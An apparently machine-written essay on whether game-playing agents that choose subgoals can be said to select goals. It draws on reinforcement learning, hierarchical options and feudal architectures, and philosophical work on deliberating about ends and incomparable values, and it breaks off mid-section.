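# Whether game-playing agents that choose subgoals are selecting goals

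## The dispute over goals in game-playing agents

A game-playing agent is a program that takes in the state of a game and decides what to do next. Stockfish, a chess program, picks one move at a time. Agents for strategy games also make larger decisions, such as whether to build up an economy or go to war, and each can shape hundreds of smaller ones. Many researchers describe these larger decisions as choosing goals. Others think this description is wrong, or true only in a weak sense, because the agent never chooses what it is playing for.

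A single position in a war game is enough to show the disagreement. The agent has one group of soldiers to spare. It can send them either to seize a mine, which will bring in money for as long as the agent holds it, or to attack an enemy outpost, which will weaken the opponent now. The agent estimates its chance of winning after each choice and picks the one with the higher estimate. Suppose it picks the mine. For the next few minutes the soldiers march there, fight whoever stands in the way and hold the ground, and the agent's orders make sense only in light of that target.

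One side claims that the agent has chosen a goal, because two targets were open to it, nobody told it which to take, and it settled on one and organised its behaviour around it. The other side replies that the agent has only chosen a means. On this view, the agent was trying to win before it looked at the map and is still trying to win afterwards. If its estimates had favoured the outpost, it would have attacked the outpost with the same goal of winning.

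Working systems routinely make this kind of decision. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built on a large language model, that plays an open-source counterpart of the empire-building game Civilization. Technology, diplomacy, city development, the army and other areas all draw on one pool of city production, so production used for soldiers can't be used for granaries. Every six turns, or immediately if hostile units appear near a city, a component called the goal generator picks a posture (expansion, consolidation, offense or survival) and sets targets with deadlines, such as three settlers and two granaries within ten turns. Yet the game itself provides only one signal of success, a final score after hundreds of turns. *STRATA* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for real-time strategy games, in which players don't take turns. A top-level agent selects the current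 priority among economy, technology, building up forces and the timing of an attack, then passes directives to subordinate agents for logistics and tactics.

### Rewards, ends and means

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the *reward*. A designer writes the rule that determines the reward after each step. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze in which the agent receives −1 for every time step. An agent that maximises its total reward will therefore look for the shortest path, although the designer never wrote that instruction into it. For chess, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) describe the usual rule in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

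A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a policy may be as simple as a lookup table or may involve a search through possible futures. *Value* is the total future reward that an agent expects from a state or a choice. If the designer rewards only the final result, the agent receives no reward when its soldiers capture the mine. The capture can still have high value, because the agent wins more often when it holds the mine. An agent that looked only at its next reward would have no reason to prefer the mine to the outpost, or either to standing still.

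The *fixed objective* is the one quantity, such as winning or total score, that an agent's planning or training serves to increase and that the agent does not choose. In the position above, it is winning. A *subgoal* is a state or result that an agent pursues because it expects this to help it reach something else. A *final end* is something pursued for its own sake. Calling winning the agent's fixed objective, rather than its final end, leaves open whether a program pursues anything for its own sake, which some of the disputants deny.

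Amir and colleagues observe that, in practice, modellers often treat states with high reward as end goals and states with high value as subgoals. By that convention the mine is a subgoal. Oddly, the convention also makes the line between ends and means depend on where the designer put the reward. For example, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) report in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* that OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team battle game Dota 2 in April 2019, was rewarded in training for destroying the enemy's towers as well as for winning. Destroying a tower was therefore both a step towards victory and a source of reward in itself. The fixed objective in such a system is the weighted total of all its rewards, and a person watching it attack a tower could not tell how much the tower's own reward contributed to the attack and how much the prospect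 of winning did.

### What "selecting a goal" can mean

Some of the disagreement is about words. In *What's the Goal?*, an article on depression and anxiety, Migó and Treadway (2026) find no consensus on how to define a goal in models of behaviour. Researchers have used the term to mean a desired state, a multi-step routine, something close to a habit, a reward function or a task set. These definitions give different answers about the mine. If a goal is a desired state, then holding the mine is a goal and the agent selected it. If a goal is a reward function, the agent selected nothing, because the rule that produces its rewards did not change. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* starts from the reward-based definition (the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent"). On that definition, an ordinary game-playing agent cannot choose its goal no matter how well it plays, and no experiment on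 the agent could show otherwise.

Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute, because people do several different things when they select goals, and a machine might do only some of them.

A chess player in the middle of a tournament game can attack the enemy king or go after a weak pawn on the other side of the board. She is trying to win in either case, and she picks the plan that seems more likely to win the game. This is *ranking subgoals*, which means choosing what to pursue next by how well it serves one fixed objective. It can be extremely hard, and strong players spend years getting better at it, but she always knows that the better plan is the one that gives her the better chance of winning.

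That evening she is at home, partway through a friendly game, and she is hungry. She can play on or she can go to dinner. Dinner is not a way of winning at chess, and chess will not feed her. Both goals were there before the evening began and both will be there tomorrow, so what she has to settle is which of them gets the next hour. This is *choosing between standing goals*: deciding which of several top-level goals to pursue now, when none of them is a means to another. The position on the board cannot tell her the answer. (If she eats only because hunger is spoiling her play, dinner has become a means to winning and she is ranking subgoals again.)

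Some years later she gives up chess for medicine. If she played chess for its own sake and now cares about treating patients for its own sake, she is *choosing a final end*, which means adopting, revising or dropping something pursued for its own sake. She did not have to do this in the pawn or dinner examples. But perhaps she only ever played for the prize money and has worked out that doctors earn more. In that case she has ranked two ways of earning an income, and her final ends have not changed. An observer who saw her sell her chess books and enrol at a medical school could not tell which had happened, because the difference lies in why she did it. This makes the question hard to settle from behaviour alone, in people as well as in programs.

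Nobody disputes that the agent with the mine and the outpost ranks subgoals, since that is part of the position. The dispute is over whether this should count as selecting a goal, a phrase the two sides often use differently.

People who say that game-playing agents select goals mostly mean subgoals. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI Five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the main paper on the system, asks whether the agent plans to attack a tower or just deals as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. Raiman and colleagues trained small neural networks to read the agent's internal memory and predict which buildings its team would attack. They found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game against the champions, the networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to take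 them. In another, the predicted attack on a tower vanished when a defender turned up. Nobody had built a list of targets into the system, so the result was a discovery about how it works. Raiman and colleagues write of "subgoals" at the start of their paper and of the emergence of "goals" at the end, but the evidence is the same in both places. It bears on whether the agent represents a target at all, and doesn't test whether the agent could adopt or drop a final goal.

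The two descriptions can apply to the same design without conflict. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) built a two-level agent for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The upper level "picks a new goal" and the lower level works out how to reach it. They also explain that the agent sets these goals to maximise cumulative reward from the game. Simon (1967) had used the word just as loosely in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*. He described how the chess programs of his day weighed several "goals" in selecting a move, including protecting pieces and controlling the centre. He also pointed out that in a program made of nested subroutines, everything the program does serves the routine at the top.

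Choosing between standing goals seems different from choosing subgoals. *Neural Networks With Motivation* (Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated agent in a small grid of four rooms that offered water, food, sleep and play. The agent's appetite for each grew while it was elsewhere and dropped to zero when it visited. Meeting one need was not a step towards meeting another, so the agent had to divide its time among them. A sceptic could still object that the agent learned to maximise a single sum, in which each reward was multiplied by the current strength of the matching appetite. Its behaviour can therefore be described either as choosing between standing goals or as ranking visits by how much each would add to that sum.

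Critics of the claim tend to mean final ends, and some apply a very strict standard. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that an algorithm's goals always come from the people who supply its instructions, objectives and data. He contrasts algorithms with living things, which manufacture themselves. A cell keeps producing its own parts, and nobody gave it the goal of staying alive. Jaeger grants that an algorithm may select among tasks, or even among objective functions, without direct human intervention, but he does not count this as setting its own goals. By his standard, neither choosing mines and outposts as subgoals nor the behavior of the agent in the four rooms would qualify.

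Definitions of general intelligence show the same split. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) lists two well-known ones. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence by how well an agent can reach goals across many different environments. Andrea Roli and colleagues hold that a truly general AI would have to identify and refine its goals without human intervention. Winning a strategy game is at least slight evidence of the ability that Legg and Hutter describe. It is evidence of what Roli and colleagues require only if picking the mine counts as identifying a goal, which is disputed.

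Much work falls between these positions. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) reserves the word "agent" for systems that start with a given set of goals and develop new ones while pursuing them. For example, an agent that has learned from its peers to crack open certain objects may go on to try this on every object it meets. That description fits both an agent for which cracking things open has become a final goal and one that is applying a subgoal beyond its original use. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish agents by who supplies their goals. In the standard case engineers define the goals beforehand, while an autotelic agent generates its own and learns to reach them. The psychologist Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, likewise separates choosing which goals to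 pursue from pursuing goals that someone else has set. His proposed agent selects its own reward function by using a higher-order function to score the candidates, and a critic will ask whether that higher-order function is simply the fixed objective moved up a level.

On a more demanding form of the reply, an agent really selects a goal only when its options are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Two estimated chances of winning are always comparable, because either one is larger or they are the same.

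### Why the answer matters

Writers on AI cite game programs to show that great competence needs no emotion. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that is "neither happy nor sad" but plays better than the best humans. The essay also argues that a chess player can win without a separate drive to protect pawns, and will probably play better without one, since a pawn is worth protecting only when that helps to win. A companion essay, *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, recommends predicting a chess program's next move by finding the move most likely to win. On this view, such programs act as if they wanted things because doing so helps them win, and they don't need human-like feelings to do it.

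How much the example shows depends on what emotion is for. Emotion may help settle which goal comes first, as in Simon's theory that it interrupts one pursuit when a more urgent need arises. If so, a program with one fixed objective may never have had to make that kind of choice. Its success would then be good evidence that ranking subgoals needs no emotion, and much weaker evidence about agents with several goals of their own. But if choosing the mine over the outpost is the same kind of decision on a small scale, game programs have been making it for decades without any feelings, and the example is considerably stronger evidence about those agents too.

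The distinction also has practical uses outside AI. Migó and Treadway note that researchers fix the reward function in a typical laboratory learning task, whereas people in everyday life often select or infer it themselves. They suggest that some people with depression or anxiety learn normally from rewards, but have trouble because of the goals they select, such as complete certainty about something nobody can know. If they are right, a test that supplies the goal will not detect this problem.

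Evidence on the dispute includes philosophical arguments about whether people can reason about their ends, mathematical results on what a single scale of reward can represent, and studies of people and animals with several needs at once. Researchers have also run experiments to find out what trained game agents pursue, and have built agents that start with no stated goal.

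## Philosophical arguments about choosing ends

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, denied that anyone deliberates about ends. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and considers how to reach it. This description fits the agent with the mine and the outpost, which has winning as a fixed end and computes only how to win. But if the description fits people equally well, critics who say that game agents merely rank means, and so do not select goals, have not identified a difference between agents and people.

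### Whether people deliberate about ends

Many modern philosophers think that people also reason about ends. The most extreme position is that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, a view for which *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites a 1962 paper by Aurel Kolnai. On this view, working out the most efficient way to reach a settled goal would hardly count as practical reasoning. A milder and more common point is that the doctor's end was once an open question. She may not ask herself today whether to heal, but she presumably once asked herself whether to become a doctor.

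Some of these philosophers cite Aristotle in support of their view. The Greek phrase translated as "means" is closer to "things toward the end", and Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, points out that a thing can contribute to an end by causing it or by being part of it. A cloak causes warmth, for example, whereas friendship is part of a flourishing life. Wiggins calls such a part a constituent of the end. Someone who asks how much room friendship should have in her life is asking about a "thing toward the end", but she is also working out what the end is.

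Henry Richardson built a theory on *specification*, his term for replacing a vague end with a more definite version of it. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, a chapter of his book on reasoning about final ends, presents it as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to finding means. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, illustrates it with Aramis, a French transport project on which government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. The idea was a programmable metro seat that would carry each passenger from one station to another with no changes or stops. Millgram asks "build what?", since nobody could order a single part from that description. The engineers had to finish deciding what they wanted before they could look for means.

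Even if all this is true, the deciding may not be rational. People may settle on one version of a vague end just because they happen to like it. In his earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson looks for part of the answer in a person's other ends, which bear on how best to specify any one of them. A city that wants Aramis, for example, also wants to stay solvent and keep its passengers alive, which rules out some designs.

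Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, thinks Aristotle meant it literally when he said that we do not deliberate about ends. He repeated the denial several times. If "things toward the end" included deciding what the end is, she argues, he could no longer distinguish them from ends. And when he discussed how people arrive at a conception of happiness, he used verbs such as "search for" and "define", never the verb for deliberating, which he kept for practical matters within a person's power. On her reading, nature sets our ends, and we can reason about them but not choose them. A strict Aristotelian would therefore deny that either people or chess programs select goals. Her case about the text is strong, but people who search for and define their ends are still doing what Wiggins and Richardson had in mind, even if Aristotle would not have called it deliberating.

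A game agent doesn't have to specify its fixed objective. The rules of chess define checkmate, so a program that aims to win never has to work out what winning means. Choosing subgoals does involve something that looks like specification. The Civilization-style agent in *SAGA* picks "expansion", which is nearly as thin as the description of Aramis, and turns it into three settlers and two granaries within ten turns. But the final score can show that one version of "expansion" is better than another. The engineers of Aramis had no such score, because they were also deciding what would count as a good Aramis.

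### Incommensurable and incomparable

The more demanding critics require not only specification but also incomparable options. Philosophers have often used "incomparable" and "incommensurable" as synonyms, but distinguishing them helps in assessing this requirement.

Two things are *incommensurable* when no common unit measures both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces the idea to Greek mathematics. The Greeks could see that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but without irrational numbers they could not express exactly how much longer. Incomparability is a stronger condition, under which neither thing is better and the two are not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang observes in *Hard Choices* (2017) that no unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each add to a person's well-being, yet the achievement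 plainly adds more. A choice between incommensurable things can therefore be easy. Incomparable things, however, are always incommensurable, because a common scale would rank them.

A comparison must also be made in some respect. The mine and the outpost can both be measured in percentage points of winning chance when the agent compares how much each would help it win. There may be no common unit for comparing how beautiful a game each would make, but the agent never makes that comparison.

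### The small-improvement test

The standard example of incomparability comes from Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, so it is tempting to call them equally good. The small-improvement test checks whether that can be right. Call the legal career L, the musical career M, and the same legal career with a slightly higher salary L+. Suppose she judges that:

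1. L is neither better nor worse than M.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than M.

If L and M were equally good, anything better than L would also be better than M. L+ is better than L by the second judgement, so it would be better than M, which contradicts the third judgement. L and M are therefore not equally good. Neither is better than the other by the first judgement, so none of the three usual relations holds between them.

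One objection is that she doesn't know enough about the two lives. Chang answers with a case where ignorance is an unlikely explanation. You compare a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie only on how good they taste to you now, and neither tastes better. Whipped cream then improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. Nobody else has information about your present enjoyment that you lack. If the cream makes too little difference to notice, Chang suggests adding more until the pie has definitely improved.

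Estimates of winning chances can't produce this pattern. Suppose an agent gives the mine and the outpost 61 per cent each, and a small change on the map raises the mine to 61.1. The mine is now the better choice, as it would be after any improvement, however small. A program could still appear to show the pattern if it treated near-ties as ties and picked between them at random. It would then ignore a tiny improvement, just as the would-be clarinettist ignores the pay rise. Chang's remedy helps here too. Once the improvement exceeds the program's margin for ties, the program will take the mine every time, whereas a person may remain torn after a pay rise that she notices and welcomes.

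### Incomparability, vagueness and parity

Raz concludes from the example that the careers are incomparable. John Broome thinks instead that "better" is vague. He holds the musical career fixed and imagines a series of legal careers, ordered from dismal to magnificent. The musical career is better than the dismal ones and worse than the magnificent ones, but for some legal careers in between, neither verdict seems right. Raz would say that in these cases it is false that either career is better than the other. Broome says that each claim is neither true nor false, much as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

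Broome's argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that music is better than law, and not false that law is better than music, then law is better. If Raz's zone had blurred edges, as one would expect with a word like "better", then near its upper edge it would be false that music is better than certain legal careers, and neither true nor false that those careers are better than music. But the principle implies that those careers are better than music, which is a contradiction. The zone could therefore only have sharp edges, and Broome concludes that it does not exist. The principle is controversial, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several published counterexamples. Other defenders of vagueness argue that everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, and if this explains the cases, there is no need for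 a stranger relation.

Chang rejects both readings. She argues that if it were merely indeterminate which career is better, it would be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, and that this leaves out what makes the choice hard. (Broome denies that vagueness makes a choice unimportant.) If the careers were incomparable, the person would have no rational basis for comparing them and could only *plump*, Chang's word for selecting without guidance from reason. Yet people seem to choose careers as rational agents.

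Chang proposes that the careers are *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Lengths allow only three relations, because any difference between two lengths makes one of them greater. Values also have qualities, and she thinks that two things can differ greatly in quality without the difference favouring either. The sorbet and the pie, for example, differ a good deal in tastiness, but that difference doesn't make either one the better dessert.

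Chang argues that such things are comparable, using the example of Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems the more creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that one small difference in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. Several philosophers have questioned this argument, and its many small steps do resemble those in the argument that a heap of sand, reduced one grain at a time, is still a heap when only one grain is left.

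### How commitment settles a hard choice

If two careers are on a par, a person's reasons don't favour either. Chang argues that the person can then create a new reason. Most of our reasons are *given*, meaning they hold whether or not we endorse them. But if someone commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, as people commit to a spouse or a cause, she makes that excitement a further reason for her to be a philosopher. She may then have most reason to choose philosophy over law. She could also *drift*, taking the legal job because it is safe or will please her parents, without committing to any feature of it. Chang counts both as rational, but only commitment lets a person determine for herself what she has most reason to do.

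In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang objects that current AI systems assume one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and so force a ranking onto hard choices. She says machines can't commit to an option for us, and she wants them to recognise such choices and hand them back to people. This is mainly a claim about who should settle human choices, so a critic would need a further argument to show that no machine could ever commit itself to an end of its own.

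Hard choices can also lead someone through a series of reasonable-looking switches that leaves her far worse off. Suppose the clarinettist is later offered a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down. It too may be on a par with music, so she may switch, then switch back to a slightly worse musical career, and so on. Her commitment to music seems to protect her by giving her a reason to stay. Anders Herlitz objects that theories like Chang's, in which people consult given reasons first and commitments afterwards, break the basic consistency rule that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when some of the alternatives disappear. Theories that break this rule can still allow the harmful series of switches, although Herlitz thinks extra conditions on the later step might prevent it.

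### Whether goal selection requires incomparable ends

The best argument for the strict condition is that when a scale already ranks the options, choosing among them looks like calculation. Richardson's chapter *Value incommensurability* (1994) argues that if one common measure covers all values, deliberation becomes maximisation, and the measure itself seems beyond question because the deliberator uses it to assess everything else. Winning is this kind of measure for a chess program.

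Raz gives the example of a woman who is indignant when someone offers her a large sum to leave her husband for a month. He thinks her refusal to compare the two is part of what it takes to have that kind of companionship, not a sign that she values her husband's company above the money. If so, an agent that converts everything into chances of winning could not have an end of this kind. But this shows only that some ends require incomparability, while the strict condition requires it for all ends.

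Ordinary cases count against the strict condition. Suppose a woman with offers from a law firm and an orchestra thinks hard about both lives and concludes that music is clearly better for her. She joins the orchestra and plays for the sake of playing. Her sister has the same offers, can't rank them, and drifts into law because the firm called first. The strict condition seems to get these cases backwards, since it implies that the sister selected a goal and the musician, whose options were comparable, did not.

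The condition is also too broad. A diner torn between pie and sorbet hasn't adopted a new final end by ordering the sorbet. A programmer could also satisfy the condition by building an agent that scores plans separately for territory and elegance, has no rate of exchange between the two scores, and picks at random whenever one plan is better for territory and another for elegance. The agent would choose between incomparable plans many times in a game.

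It is also awkward for the definition of goal selection to depend on a live dispute about value. Of the three readings above, only Raz's makes the two careers incomparable in the strict sense. Donald Regan holds that of any two things, described fully enough, either one is better or they are exactly equal. If he is right, the strict condition implies that no human has ever selected a goal. Critics could loosen the condition to require only that neither option would be better than the other after a small improvement. That would cover Broome's and Chang's readings too, but the woman who clearly preferred music would still not qualify.

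A weaker condition fits these cases better. It requires only that the options be ends, whether or not they are comparable. The musician weighed law and music as lives to lead for their own sake, so she chose an end, even if one life was clearly better. The agent weighs the mine and the outpost only as ways to win, so it is ranking subgoals, and would be even if its estimates were very vague.

A sceptic can object that the musician also had a scale, because she ranked both careers as means to a good life. Wiggins's distinction offers a reply, since a career is a large part of a life rather than a means to it. She also need not use the same scale every time. Richardson separates the claim that one common value settles every conflict from the weaker claim that each conflict has some value that settles it, which may differ from case to case. A person may rank law against music by one consideration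 and work against family by another, with no single quantity that she is always trying to increase, whereas an ordinary game agent is designed to increase one.

The weaker condition is not always easy to apply. OpenAI Five's designers rewarded it for destroying towers as well as for winning, so destroying a tower was both part of its fixed objective and a means to victory. One could argue that when the agent weighed a tower against something else that carried its own reward, it was comparing ends. The natural answer is that it was comparing contributions to a total whose weights the engineers had set, and that it could not conclude that towers should not count. But whether those contributions are ends depends on whether the agent pursues anything for its own sake, and we can't determine that from the condition alone.

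### Changing a final goal

*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) focuses on the ability to give up an end that one already has, which is different from the ability to choose between ends on offer. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it finds its own way to a set goal, but Totschnig reserves *full autonomy* for an agent that decides for itself what its goal will be. He discusses a model in which an agent sets its own agenda of goals, but he classes all of these goals as subordinate because a given ordering of preferences determines which ones the agent will choose. By that standard, a game agent that sets its own targets in order to win is at most weakly autonomous.

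Several writers on advanced AI, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued that a rational agent would never change its final goal. Such an agent evaluates every action by its current goal, and replacing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it. People do seem to change their final goals, but on this argument they can do so only because evolution never gave them well-defined ones.

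Totschnig replies that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world. An AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible might reach a point where no paper and no people are left. If it thinks that a bent piece of wire is no longer a paper clip in such a world, it will stop well short of converting the universe. He argues that more exact wording only postpones the problem, because even the definition of the metre relies on "light", "vacuum" and "second", whose meanings rest on physical theories that could turn out to be wrong. He adds that an AI with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal needs some value to support it, and would drop a goal that had none. This last step is the least secure, because an AI might understand that nothing justifies making paper clips and still make them. Totschnig needs a reason why this understanding would change what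 the AI does, and his opponents deny that it would.

Totschnig accepts that the systems of his day kept their goals fixed, and attributes this to the narrow range of things they could learn about. This explanation fits Stockfish, since no discovery about the world would change what checkmate is. It fits the agent in *SAGA* less well, because that agent runs on a language model trained on much more than the game. Totschnig expects that kind of breadth to make a final goal open to revision, although the game still scores the agent in the same way.

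*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a computer scientist's response to Totschnig, also rejects the argument that a rational agent would never change its final goal. No agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly, so it might change its goal by mistake, which is hardly a choice. Agents short of time or wary of risk don't always take the action with the highest expected payoff, so some might change their goals deliberately, which could be a choice.

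Dennis's other objection bears more directly on games. She doubts that full autonomy requires changing one's final goal. She imagines an AI with the permanent goal of serving humanity, which makes paper clips until the world has enough and then makes something else. Totschnig would presumably call it weakly autonomous, because its final goal never changes. Dennis replies that philosophers haven't settled what autonomy means, and that many lay people would call such a system fully autonomous. The same argument can defend game-playing agents if "win" replaces "serve humanity" and settlers replace paper clips. It is somewhat weaker there, because much of the apparent autonomy of Dennis's AI would come from constantly having to work out what serving humanity consists in, as the engineers had to work out what Aramis was. A chess program has nothing comparable to work out about winning.

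## How hierarchical reinforcement learning chooses subgoals

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning* offers better evidence of what an agent is pursuing than behaviour alone, because the designers write down what each layer of the agent learns to increase. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of the field, describes hierarchical agents as learning, predicting and acting at several levels of abstraction. An upper layer makes large decisions, such as whether to take the mine, and a lower layer issues orders to individual soldiers.

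### Options

A popular way of describing such agents comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They call a multi-step skill an *option* and give it three parts:

- The *initiation set*, I, contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state while the option is running.
- The *termination condition*, β, gives the probability that the option stops in each state the agent reaches.

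Their example is an option for opening a door, which the agent can start only where there is a door. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the agent recognises that the door is open. An option for capturing the mine might be available whenever the agent has soldiers to spare and a route to the mine. Its policy would be to march the soldiers there and fight off defenders, and β would be 0 until the soldiers held the mine or had all died, and then 1. Options can also have a time limit, like the ten-turn deadlines in *SAGA*.

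A separate rule, the *policy over options*, picks one of the options available in the current state. That option controls the agent's actions until it terminates, and then the policy over options picks again. Sutton and colleagues treat a single action as an option that lasts one step, so the agent can compare "capture the mine" directly with "move this soldier north".

To compare them, the agent needs an estimate of what each option is worth. Write Q(s, o) for the total future reward that the agent expects if it starts option o in state s and chooses as well as it can afterwards. One learning method corrects this estimate every time an option ends:

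Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α × (r + γᵏ × max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o))

The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the one on the left. The symbols are:

- s is the state in which the agent started option o, and s′ is the state in which the option ended.
- k is the number of time steps that the option lasted.
- γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. For every step that the agent has to wait for a reward, the reward counts γ times as much.
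- r is the total reward that the agent received while the option was running, discounted in the same way.
- max Q(s′, o′) is the highest current estimate among the options o′ available in s′.
- α (alpha) is the step size, which determines how far a single experience moves the estimate.

The first two terms inside the brackets are the reward collected while the option ran and the discounted value of the best next choice. Their sum is a new estimate of the option's value. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error, and the agent corrects a fraction α of it. The rule doesn't include the option's own target, so capturing the mine raises Q only if it brings in reward or leads to a state from which the agent expects more reward.

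Options make it faster to find a good policy. Sutton and colleagues show this with a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with the goal in one of the hallways. A program that planned one cell at a time worked out correct values for the cells next to the goal, then for their neighbours, and after two rounds it still had no useful values for most of the grid. When it planned with ready-made options for walking to each hallway, it had useful values for every cell after two rounds.

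Sutton and colleagues also point out that an agent can ultimately do just as well by choosing single actions. Relying on fixed skills can even reduce its reward. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, where an agent choosing individual movements might have learned to push and jiggle. An agent with unlimited time to compute could therefore do without subgoals altogether and perform no worse on its fixed objective. People can't give up their final ends in this way without losing something they cared about for its own sake.

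### The mine and the outpost in numbers

Suppose the designers of the war-game agent give it a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for everything else, and set the discount at 0.98 per step. Capturing the mine takes 4 steps and leads to a state worth 0.62. Attacking the outpost takes 2 steps and leads to a state worth 0.60. The agent receives no reward on the way, so each option is worth the value of the state it leads to, multiplied by 0.98 for each step.

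| Option | Steps | Value on arrival | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the outpost | 2 | 0.60 | 0.576 |
| Capture the mine | 4 | 0.62 | 0.572 |
| Capture the mine, after an improvement | 4 | 0.63 | 0.581 |

The agent attacks the outpost. The mine would leave it in a better position, but the two extra steps reduce the mine's value by more than the better position adds. Suppose a scout then finds the mine to be richer than expected, which raises its value on arrival to 0.63. Going to the mine is now worth 0.581, so the agent goes there instead. The two options are equal when the mine's value on arrival is about 0.6247, and above that the agent chooses the mine.

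An agent that started with a poor estimate would approach these figures gradually. If it valued the mine option at 0.50 and had a step size of 0.1, one capture that led to the state worth 0.62 would raise the estimate to 0.507, a tenth of the way to 0.572.

The agent values both subgoals by its discounted chance of winning, and it could value a retreat or a new granary in the same way. This assumes that one number can represent everything the agent is after, which is not true for every set of preferences. The engineers also decide how much a delay reduces a subgoal's value. If they had set the discount at 0.99 and the values on arrival had stayed the same, the agent would have chosen the mine in the original position, by 0.596 to 0.588. Even with an identical map and identical forecasts, the agent would pursue a different target because of a setting that it did not choose.

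So far, an agent that sets off for the mine has to keep going until the option ends. Sutton and colleagues also consider an agent that compares, at every step, the value of continuing with the value of choosing again. They prove that dropping an option whenever choosing again is worth more never reduces the expected reward, and increases it if the agent can reach a situation where that happens. In one of their tasks, an agent had to cross an open space using options that each led to a landmark. It took 600 steps when it had to reach each landmark before choosing again, and 474 when it could switch options early. The best possible route took 425 steps.

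Suppose the soldiers are now two steps from the richer mine, so continuing is worth 0.605. The outpost's defenders then leave. Attacking the outpost would take three steps and lead to a state worth 0.65, so switching is worth 0.612. The soldiers turn round, because the agent keeps a target only while no other option is worth more.

### Managers and workers

An option doesn't have to represent its target. The option for capturing the mine is a set of rules for acting and stopping, from which an observer might infer the target. In manager-and-worker designs, by contrast, one part of the agent sets an explicit target and another part acts to reach it.

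Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, built an early system of this kind to find a goal in a maze. They divided the maze into quarters, then each quarter into quarters, and so on, with a manager for every region at every level. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the current region, but only the lowest level moved through the maze.

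Two principles govern the hierarchy. Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out an order, whether or not this helps with the order the manager received. A sub-manager that fails to carry out its order gets no reward, even if the result happens to fulfill the manager's order. Under *information hiding*, a sub-manager has no information about its manager's task.

In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, Dayan and Hinton's system at first learned more slowly than an ordinary single-level learner, because it wasted moves on commands it could not carry out, but later it learned much faster. Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal. The system was slow to stop searching the old location, but then it explored efficiently because its lower levels had already learned to move around the maze. They had even learned large moves that were no use in reaching the first goal.

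Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the idea with neural networks and tested it on Atari games. Their Manager does not choose from a list of targets. It converts what is on the screen into a point in an abstract space, which it learns for itself, and it expresses each goal as a direction in that space. The Worker chooses the actions and receives an additional reward for moving in the directions that the Manager set:

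Worker's additional reward at time t = average over i = 1, …, c of cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ)

Here sₜ is the agent's current point in the space, sₜ₋ᵢ is where it was i steps earlier, and gₜ₋ᵢ is the direction the Manager set at that time. The number of steps, c, was 10 in the experiments. The cosine is 1 if the agent moved exactly as directed, 0 if it moved at right angles, and −1 if it moved the opposite way.

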